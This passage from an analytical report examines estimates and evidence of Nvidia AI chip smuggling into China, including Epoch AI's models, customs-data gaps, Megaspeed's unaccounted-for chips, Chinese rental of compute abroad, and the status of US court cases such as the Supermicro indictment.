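The comparison between Epoch AI's two models is more informative, because the diversion model relies heavily on indictments and corporate records that the resale model's seller counts don't use. But the evidence still overlaps. Several broker deals from 2024 appear in both models, and some of the servers that the Financial Times described may be the same ones as in the Supermicro indictment. Each model's total can also change by several hundred thousand H100e under reasonable choices for a single number, which is the detection rate in the diversion model and sales per seller in the resale model. The medians of 530,000 and 700,000 show that the models' assumptions are compatible, but a rather different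 pair of assumptions could have matched equally well.

Despite these problems, the evidence for large-scale smuggling doesn't depend on the simulations. The case list totals 190,000 H100e after discounts for the two largest cases and before any allowance for undetected smuggling. That total would fall below 100,000 only if the suspicions about Megaspeed and most of the Supermicro allegations were wrong. The simulations are much less useful for deciding between 300,000 and a million.

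### What the same researchers predicted in 2023

Before there was much evidence of large deals, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) described the same two pathways and estimated how many chips smugglers could bring in during 2025 if they made a serious effort. The overall median was 5,500 chips, with a 95 percent interval of 150 to 200,000. Later the same month, CNAS published the summary by Fist and Grunewald, who expected thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year under the same condition, with a median of 12,500 for 2024.

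They estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in 11 times that many chips in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, which is about 50 times Grunewald and Aird's forecast and above the top of their interval. Either smuggling grew far beyond what they thought likely, or the later estimates are too high.

Press reports from 2024 are good evidence that smuggling grew. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird had found mostly small deals and expected only hundreds of chips to be smuggled that year. By the end of 2024, single reported orders involved thousands. Grunewald and Aird had also lowered their estimate because of a general sense that smuggling large quantities "is harder in practice than it seems from afar". The deals reported since then suggest that they were too cautious.

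But CNAS's 2025 figure can't show how wrong the forecast was, because it is another estimate, made with the same model structure and different inputs. The 2023 paper expected a shell-company operation to bring in about 1,500 chips in 2025 and a cloud operation about 14,000. In the 2025 paper, shell companies supply most of the chips, and the cloud pathway has only a 20 percent chance of being used at scale. The two largest cases in Epoch AI's list now look more like the cloud pathway, since both involve companies that placed very large orders. The 2023 paper may therefore have been right about which method would matter most, although its numbers were much too low.

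### Evidence since April 2026

Epoch AI's estimate has not changed since it was published. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its database of chip owners on 30 April, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Its *Geopolitics of AI* page, which lists work up to November 2026, still gives the median of 660,000 and the same interval.

Customs records have since provided a check that doesn't depend on a detection rate or on what sellers say. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap, because an exporter in Malaysia has to hide the shipment from people enforcing the American rules, while the importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring it.

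If the whole $3.2 billion difference consisted of AI servers, it would represent 128,000 H100e at about $25,000 per chip, the price in the H100 cases on Epoch AI's list. At the lower price per H100e in the Supermicro case, where half of the chips were B200s, it would represent about 180,000. Between about a fifth and a little over a quarter of the 660,000 would then have gone through one country.

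Trade records can also differ for innocent reasons. Customs offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the final destination known when the goods leave. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a Hong Kong dealer who later resells them in mainland China, China may record them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia records them as exports to Hong Kong. The data may also include servers without AI chips. The finding makes a total in the low hundreds of thousands more believable, but does little to support the upper half of Epoch AI's range. It also can't be added to the known cases, because some of the same machines may be in both.

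C4ADS searched for individual transactions and found far fewer chips. It reported in September 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per chip, those shipments would contain about 540 chips, for a total of about 600, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

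C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents explicitly named, and smugglers often label their goods as something else. It thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, which is fair. But the documents can't show whether the true volume is a hundred or a thousand times larger, so anyone who needs a national total still has to rely on one of the simulations.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

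Estimates of how much of China's computing power is smuggled range from a few percent to more than half. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the total includes. CNAS compared the chips smuggled in 2024 with the other chips China acquired that year, including Huawei's Ascend chips and a reported one million H20s. Its median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the computing power for training, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. The median was lower for running finished models, at 6 percent, because H20s are much more useful for that work and so make up more of the total.

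The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reported a higher estimate from Grunewald in mid-2025, that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's training capacity in 2024, with CNAS's median at the bottom of the range. The article's figure may come from a different calculation, but readers who want to check the method are better off using the paper's figure.

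ChinaTalk gives the most detailed breakdown of China's total, up to about the end of 2025:

| Source of computing power | Median H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16 percent |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16 percent |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32 percent |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 36 percent |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 100 percent |

Excluding remote use raises the smuggled share from 16 to 25 percent. Epoch AI's figure of "roughly a third" also excludes remote use, and it combines a higher estimate of smuggling with a lower estimate of legal imports and Chinese-made chips. At the top of Epoch AI's interval, more than half of the computing power inside China would be smuggled. If Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e replaced ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate in the table, the smuggled share would be about 22 percent.

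A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, estimated China's computing power from how much its AI models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. He and Zakaria worked separately, so the match gives some support to the total. The match doesn't support the smuggling figure, because removing all the smuggled chips would leave 2.4 million H100e, well within the article's interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

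A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech as a possible official check. The speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 does about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, so the figure is about 1.6 million H100e if the official was counting in 16-bit. That is about halfway between ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China, which are 1.8 million with smuggled chips and 1.4 million without. It also isn't clear whether the government would count smuggled chips.

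The smuggled chips are a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The 660,000 H100e would add about 3 percentage points. Epoch AI thought smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come much closer to the largest American cloud companies. Smuggling can therefore be very important to Chinese labs but make little difference to the overall American lead.

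Some later figures combine smuggling with remote use. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's medians put the share at 52 percent, but more than two-thirds of that is remote use, which was generally legal during the period. Grunewald's statement therefore doesn't mean that almost half of China's AI computing power was smuggled.

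## Gaps in the accounts: Singapore's sales and Megaspeed's chips

Some smuggling claims begin with a mismatch between two figures that should agree, such as the number of chips a company imported and the number inspectors found. The gap may be evidence of diversion, or the figures may measure different things or cover periods that end on different dates. Nvidia's large sales to Singapore in 2024 had a mostly ordinary explanation. The 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed still have no full public explanation, and they can change Epoch AI's national estimate by about 350,000 H100e.

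### Where Nvidia sent the bills

Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2024, about $7.7 billion, to Singapore, a country of six million people. Many people suspected that the chips were going on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. By February 2025, American officials were also looking into whether DeepSeek had bought chips through third parties in Singapore, according to Gao and Heijmans (2025) in *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says*.

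The 22 percent figure is based on where customers received their bills. A multinational company can have its Singapore office pay for servers that go directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in another country. "Customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing," Nvidia said in a note quoted by Tom's Hardware. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia put Singapore's share of revenue at 18 percent and shipments to Singapore at less than 2 percent.

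Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, gave parliament a similar figure on 18 February 2025. Less than 1 percent of Nvidia's overall revenue in the October quarter came from goods that physically entered the country, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). So at most $350 million of goods arrived, and more than $7 billion went elsewhere. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, added that the goods which did arrive were in local data centres, where they served the government and large companies.

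Singapore's officials could readily know what had entered the country. They knew much less about goods that never did, and Balakrishnan told parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Tan's answer therefore refutes the idea that a fifth of Nvidia's chips passed through Singapore, but it doesn't establish where they went instead.

In the same debate, the opposition politician Jamus Lim said that Nvidia had booked $91 billion in sales in nine months, around $7 billion of it in Singapore, and that Singapore's share was about 20 percent. Seven billion is less than 8 percent of 91 billion, so he probably compared one quarter's sales in Singapore with nine months of sales worldwide. Lim thought the accounting was legitimate and did not allege smuggling, but he worried that such a lopsided figure would provoke the United States.

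People kept citing the figure after both Nvidia and the minister had explained it. CNAS's June 2025 paper cites 18 percent, which is the share for the whole fiscal year, not a correction of the 22 percent. Both figures are based on billing.

The Singapore figure would be a poor measure of smuggling. If smugglers had bought everything that Nvidia billed to Singapore and shipped elsewhere that quarter, at about $25,000 per chip, they would have obtained roughly 290,000 chips in three months, twice CNAS's median estimate for all of 2024. Even if CNAS's estimate is much too low, most of the money must have come from ordinary customers.

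The figure can't serve as an upper limit either. Nvidia sells mainly to server makers, so if a front company in Singapore buys servers from an American maker, Nvidia's accounts may show only the sale to the maker. Even investigators with police powers can lose track of goods further down the chain. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that when Singapore looked into a suspected server fraud in March 2025, its law minister said he did not know whether the machines had stayed in Malaysia.

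At best, a sudden rise in billing through Singapore was a reason to ask Nvidia which customers were behind it and where it had delivered their orders. The public can no longer see such a rise, because in late 2025 Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters instead of by billing location. What an American cloud company pays for through its Singapore office now counts as American revenue, so a fall in Singapore's share across that change is not evidence that smuggling has declined. The new figures don't show where the chips go either, since a Taiwanese server maker's purchases count as Taiwanese wherever the servers end up.

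### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

Customs records are more useful here because they cover goods that crossed a border. In December 2025, Bloomberg published an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, based on customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to a summary in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). No other company in Southeast Asia had bought as many.

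Megaspeed had little visible means of paying for its chips. It began as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, and was sold twice in 2023. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner four days after the second sale. At the end of that year, Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash, enough for about 170 chips at the average price in the customs records.

In late 2025 Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites at the US government's request. According to Grunewald, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. A later Bloomberg report describes the shortfall differently. According to Stanciuc's account of that report in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Nvidia told US officials how many chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and its count was 50,000 too low.

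If Nvidia's sales list was 50,000 chips short, its inspectors could have found every chip on the list without looking for the rest. That would fit Nvidia's statement of mid-November 2025. After visiting the sites, Nvidia said only that the chips its partners had sent to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be".

The counts by chip type are also inconsistent. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports that more than half of the imports were Blackwells, but that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. The imports therefore included fewer than 68,000 older chips. If inspectors found 86,000 chips, at least 18,000 of them must have been Blackwells, unless the customs data missed some older chips. Perhaps the 86,000 included Blackwells in warehouses. Until someone publishes the inspection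 lists, the 50,000 figure is better read as the difference between two counts of uncertain scope than as a number of chips known to be missing.

Several things could have produced it, and different records would test each of them.

| Possible explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| Some chips arrived after the count | Dates of each delivery and inspection |
| The customs data include some chips twice | Export declarations matched to imports in the next country |
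| The chips were in storage | A count for each warehouse, with serial numbers |
| The chips were at sites Nvidia did not visit | Data centre leases and electricity bills |
| Someone sent the chips to China | Serial numbers from machines found there |

Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Blackwell chip, in November 2025, according to Stanciuc. If Nvidia's teams finished counting before those chips arrived, the chips account for about a third of the gap. Late arrivals can't explain much of the rest, because most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its report.

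Nvidia says it had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, so it is also unclear who supplied the November chips. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that internal company records Reuters obtained a year later include an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The customs value of the November imports was $787 million, close enough to the value of the order that the two may well be the same purchase.

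A server that landed in Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear as an import in both countries. Unless Bloomberg removed such cases, they inflate the 136,000 figure. Replacements for faulty parts would also raise imports without raising the number of chips in use, and the Commerce Department has let Nvidia send Megaspeed replacements since the ban. Neither double counting nor replacements is likely to account for tens of thousands of chips. Chips in transit between two sites could explain a shortfall for a few days or weeks, but not for a year.

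Some of Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips may have been in storage. The company had a good reason to buy more chips than it could install, because a new American permit system for Southeast Asia, which the Trump administration scrapped, was due to start on 15 May 2025. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before that date. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that customers often keep servers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

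But at $2 an hour per chip, a company that left 50,000 chips in boxes for six months would forgo about $440 million in rent, and Blackwells rent for more than older chips. It could accept that for a while if its data centres were late, but it would be odd to do so for long.

Nvidia has relied mainly on this explanation. It told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the products, but did not say how many chips were in them. By November 2026 Huang was saying that Nvidia had "counted every one". He has also testified that Megaspeed didn't seem to want inspectors to see all the boxes. Those statements can both be true, because Megaspeed's apparent reluctance came before the ban of June 2025 and the fuller count came later. Nvidia would support its case better by publishing the count for each warehouse than by giving another assurance.

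**Other sites.** Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators. Two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment. Megaspeed may have used those two sites under another company's name. If it didn't, Nvidia's list was wrong, which would make the 86,000 doubtful as well as the 50,000. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it, so new inspectors would also have to find out where the servers held there went.

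Chips in use are harder to hide than chips in storage. Grunewald writes that $2.5 billion worth of similar servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. At that ratio, 50,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price would need about 70 megawatts, and a local electricity company would know if it was supplying that much.

Before late 2026, the public evidence of diversion was mostly circumstantial. In 2024, Megaspeed gave investors a Mandarin presentation about a very large Nvidia cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Cryptopolitan reports that investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed, which was advertising for people to work on restricted Nvidia GPUs near a Shanghai site.

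In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwells at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (reprinted by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the server maker Gigabyte then identified a rack there as a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, and that how the rack got to China is unconfirmed. A manufacturer's identification of a specific machine is much better evidence than a gap between totals. But the rack holds 72 chips, and because it was a manufacturer's sample, they may not be among the 136,000 that Megaspeed imported.

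In the largest allegation, two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. That chip count is more than half the total implied by Epoch AI's median estimates for 2024 and 2025, so it would need support from contracts or shipping records before anyone adds it to a total.

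Megaspeed denies that it smuggled any chips and says it follows all relevant laws, including US export controls. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had found no diversion in its own inquiries. Bloomberg had found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China when it first reported the gap.

### The investigation by December 2026

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* gives these dates. The two departments issued it on 17 November 2026, at the height of a political scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang.

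The departments did not publish what the agents had found. They promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not an accusation. About a week later the US government put Megaspeed on its list of restricted firms, along with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) attributes the listings to concern about possible diversion to unauthorised users. Officials can list a company on reasonable suspicion, without taking it to court. Alibaba objected that Apex had never broken the export rules.

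Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia. They are treating it as a witness, not a target, a source told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the requests covered Megaspeed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. Matching Nvidia's delivery data with the serial numbers its inspectors recorded could identify the particular machines that make up the gap of 50,000.

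On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but was still investigating whether the company or its affiliates had done so. A year earlier, Nvidia had made the much stronger claim that the chips were where they were supposed to be. No public record yet shows the 50,000 chips in China. But an innocent explanation should be fairly easy to document, and neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed has published such documents in the year since Bloomberg reported the gap.

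### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Megaspeed's best-documented business, which requires no smuggling, was installing servers in Southeast Asia and renting them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In *MegaSpeed*, SemiAnalysis's Nanos, Nishball and Patel call Alibaba its primary customer and say they had been tracking a "massive buildout" by Megaspeed in Malaysia. They could not get access to Megaspeed's cloud service for testing.

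The records that Reuters obtained contain 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. One entry is for a $2.12 billion deposit on 615 systems, and another is for a $1.52 billion order of 440 systems with Blackwells. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power to Apex. Each system works out at about $3.45 million, roughly the cost of 72 GB300s at the customs value of the November imports. If the systems were racks of 72 chips, the two entries covered about 76,000 chips.

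The $13.3 billion in approvals can't be compared directly with the $4.6 billion of recorded imports, because it includes loans, customer deposits and data centre agreements as well as equipment orders. It may also count both a customer's deposit and the servers the deposit was meant to pay for. Treating the $8.7 billion difference as missing chips would repeat the mistake people made with Singapore. An approved contract doesn't prove a delivery, and InternetUA points out that these documents neither identify the final users nor prove that any equipment reached China.

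Until November 2026, renting chips was generally legal if neither the company that owned them nor any parent company was headquartered in China. Nvidia says that Megaspeed's owners and operations are all outside China. But *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, in The New York Times, reports that its journalists found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office, where they heard that most of the company's directors were based in China. Grunewald writes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. C4ADS traced the company's ownership in September 2026 and concluded that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

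If investigators decide that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, its suppliers needed licences for the chips even if all 136,000 are still in Southeast Asia. A complete count would therefore settle the smuggling allegation, but not whether the sales were legal.

Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based firm, is in the same business as Megaspeed. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani. Law (2026), in *ByteDance Gains Access To NVIDIA Blackwell-Powered AI Chips*, describes them as 500 systems, or 72 chips in each. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) calls the 500 systems "GPUs", which understates the number of chips by a factor of 72. Its headline also presents the planned chips as already deployed, but Aolani said it was then operating hardware worth about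 $100 million, 4 percent of the planned $2.5 billion.

The full deal would give ByteDance the use of about 82,000 H100e, nearly three times the total stock that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer in January 2025. A count of chips in China would not include any of the deal's chips.

Chinese companies use rented chips for training as well as for serving customers. In late 2025, two people told reporters that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Fudzilla's *Chinese firms get their Nvidia fix in Southeast Asia* (2025). They said the practice had grown steadily since the United States restricted the H20 that April. An operator in Singapore called it "all legally compliant". Operators have an interest in saying so, but the claim was plausible under the rules of the time.

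The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips there and planned to bring the models home (Fortune, 2025). This way, their company could benefit from the chips without bringing them into China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

These arrangements weaken the common argument that a Chinese lab with a surprisingly good model must have smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote use was over a million H100e, more than twice its median for smuggled chips. Without other evidence, computing power rented abroad is the likelier explanation for such a model from a large company like Alibaba or ByteDance. This explanation is less obvious for DeepSeek, which mostly runs its own data centres, according to SemiAnalysis.

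A rental arrangement can still be unlawful. Grunewald reports that, according to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, Moonshot would be using smuggled chips without owning any, because someone had to get the servers into China first.

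Politicians often group chip smuggling with remote access. At the December hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott listed "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" in one sentence, according to Hendrix's transcript. Licence applications under the November 2026 rule should give BIS a much better record of who rents what, though the public may not see it. The deadline for existing data centres is 17 February 2027, according to *Megaspeed's $13.3 Billion in Nvidia Deals* (Pritchard, 2026).

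## What the court cases have established

Prosecutors can make companies hand over messages, bank records and shipping papers that reporters and researchers rarely see, so court cases could be the best public evidence about chip smuggling. But as of December 2026, most of the large sums cited in these cases are still allegations, and the most important trial has not begun.

### What each stage of a case proves

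An investigation shows that officials suspect something, and many investigations end without charges. In US federal courts, charges come in a complaint, in which an investigator swears to the facts before a judge, or in an indictment, approved by a grand jury of citizens who normally hear only the prosecutors' side. Both require only "probable cause", or reasonable grounds to believe that the defendant committed the crime.

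A guilty plea is much stronger evidence. The defendant admits the crime in court, usually at the risk of prison, and the judge has to find that the facts support the plea. But the plea establishes only that defendant's guilt, and others charged in the same case can still dispute everything. If they go to trial, prosecutors must prove their guilt to a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

A conviction may not establish how many chips were smuggled. Most of the charges in these cases are for conspiracy, so prosecutors have to prove that the defendants agreed to break the law, but not how many servers arrived. An acquittal doesn't rule out smuggling either, since jurors might accept that the servers went to China but doubt that the defendant knew where they were going.

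To judge a smuggling claim from a court case, a reader needs to know whether the chips were diverted, whether they reached China and who used them there. American prosecutors usually have to address where the chips were going, because a licence is required for China and Hong Kong but not for every country. They seldom need to prove who used the chips. In a fraud case like the one in Singapore, prosecutors may need to show only that the buyers lied to the seller.

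### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. In the scheme alleged in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", ordered servers as if for its own use, received them by way of Taiwan and sent them on to buyers in China. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

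The department gives separate amounts for what Company-1 bought and what went to China:

- Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.
- At least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

The second amount is about a fifth of the first. The department doesn't say what share of the other $2 billion in servers went to China, only that "massive quantities" did. Some of its other statements suggest the share was large. It says the servers Company-1 had bought were already in China by the time Supermicro's auditors came to check in August 2025. That could mean everything Company-1 had ever bought or only the machines the auditors had come to see. An FBI official also said the defendants "conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth" of servers to Chinese buyers, but that describes what they agreed to do rather than what arrived.

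News reports often merged the two amounts. California Insider's *US Charges Supermicro Cofounder, 2 Workers With Sending Nvidia Chips to China* reported that, according to the indictment, the defendants had diverted at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. The headline of Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (2026) goes further and names Supermicro as the accused, although the company is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the men had deceived Supermicro too.

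The charges currently support a range of $510 million to $2.5 billion for the value of servers smuggled. The true figure may still be close to $2.5 billion, because the $510 million is a minimum for about three weeks and covers only servers assembled in the United States. Epoch AI counts the full $2.5 billion as 141,000 H100e, so $510 million would be about 29,000 H100e at the same mix of chips.

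The diversions in those three weeks also cannot be used to estimate the rest. They totaled $510 million, or about $170 million a week, which is seven times Company-1's average weekly purchases over the two years. The department says the scheme grew "more brazen over time". Buyers also had reasons to hurry that spring, because the H20 was blocked and the permit system for Southeast Asia was about to start.

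Quotations in official announcements are a poor source for quantities, and their wording can differ between versions. In the March announcement from Washington, an FBI official accuses the defendants of "diverting hundreds of servers". In the New York prosecutors' version, the same official accuses them of "conspiring to divert significant quantities". "Hundreds" also looks too low, since $510 million would buy more than 1,000 eight-chip servers even at the gray-market price of $489,000 each. The New York prosecutors also added a footnote to their version saying that "every fact described should be treated as an allegation".

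The charges also affect how far inspections can be trusted. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived Supermicro's own auditors and prepared to deceive Commerce Department officials who were due to check on the servers in December 2025. If that is right, a clean inspection at Megaspeed or anywhere else is weaker evidence than it seems. The random checks that CNAS proposed in 2023 would also be less reliable. If smugglers could fool inspectors in half of the checks on missing chips, 229 clean checks would suggest only that fewer than 20,000 chips had been smuggled, instead of fewer than 10,000.

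### Where the case stands in December 2026

Sun had pleaded not guilty in April, but on 8 October he pleaded guilty to four counts under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Three were the conspiracy charges from March, and the fourth was obstruction of justice.

Sun's plea is the best evidence so far that the scheme existed, because a participant has now admitted to it. It is much weaker evidence of the scheme's size. None of the four offences depends on a total value, so he could plead guilty without confirming the $2.5 billion figure.

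Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* reported that his trial was originally set for 2 November 2026. Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reported that the court had moved it to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a subpoena that might matter to the defence. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. If the trial starts on time, Sun could testify against Liaw before then, but neither side has said that he will.

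On 8 December prosecutors replaced the March indictment with a broader one that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that Shao used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. He is also accused of financing purchases for Megaspeed and helping to arrange shipments, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). Shao and Chang are fugitives.

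The Associated Press's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) called this the administration's "most definitive allegation to date" that Megaspeed had helped smuggle chips. Until then, officials had publicly mentioned only an investigation and possible diversion. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants and has denied smuggling. The new charges make an innocent explanation for its 50,000 unaccounted-for chips less likely, but they don't show how many of those chips went to China.

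### The smaller cases

The other cases involve much less money, but some have got further in court.

| Case | Chips | Value | Stage reached | Where the chips went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | More than 7,000 H100s and H200s, including attempts | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner, announced December 2025 | Some to Hong Kong through Singapore; agents stopped 32 in Atlanta |
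| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s, plus H100s and H200s that agents stopped | $3.9 million in payments from China | Four people charged, November 2025 | The A100s allegedly reached China |
| ALX Solutions, California | H100s and other GPUs | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025; probably one guilty plea, January 2026 | Allegedly to China through Singapore and Malaysia |
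| Server fraud case, Singapore | Servers; no public chip count | $390 million of transactions | Three men charged, February 2025 | To Malaysia; final destination not established |
| Technology company owner, California | Servers with controlled Nvidia parts | More than $300 million | Arrested, October 2026 | Allegedly to China |

The Hao Global case is the best established of these. The company's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, admitted to smuggling, and Click2Houston (2025) called the case the first of its kind. Covering Katy, a local news site, reported that one shipment left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 and then went to Hong Kong without the required licence. US rules treat Hong Kong like the rest of China, so sending the chips there without a licence was enough for a crime. The shipment to Hong Kong doesn't show that the chips went on to the mainland.

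The count of more than 7,000 chips comes from court filings, according to Particle.news' *DOJ Secures AI-Chip Smuggling Plea as Trump Moves to Allow Limited H200*. It is consistent with the Justice Department's valuation of at least $160 million, or about $23,000 per chip. But both figures include chips that Hsu and others only tried to export, so the number that arrived must be lower.

Prosecutors charged two more men, Gong and Yuan, in connected cases. The Department of Justice (2025) announced those charges together with Hsu's plea but noted that a complaint is "merely an allegation". Only Hsu had admitted anything at that point, which matters when reading accounts that describe all three men as one smuggling network.

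The Janford Realtor case attracted national attention even though it was small. Its 400 A100s provide about one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled computing power. Prosecutors described the company as a front that had never done any real estate business.

The plea in the ALX row comes from Clough (2026), *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*. A Chinese national in Southern California pleaded guilty in a Los Angeles court to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". The court, the value and the type of crime match the ALX case, so the person who pleaded guilty is very probably one of its two defendants.

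The most recent case in the table is also one of the largest. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported the arrest in October 2026. As in the Supermicro case, the $300 million figure is for whole servers, so dividing it by the price of a bare chip would overstate the number of chips.

### The Singapore case and DeepSeek

The best-known link between a prosecution and DeepSeek comes from the Singapore case. Police charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Prosecutors only had to prove that the men had deceived the suppliers, so the case could succeed even if every server was still in Malaysia and none had reached China.

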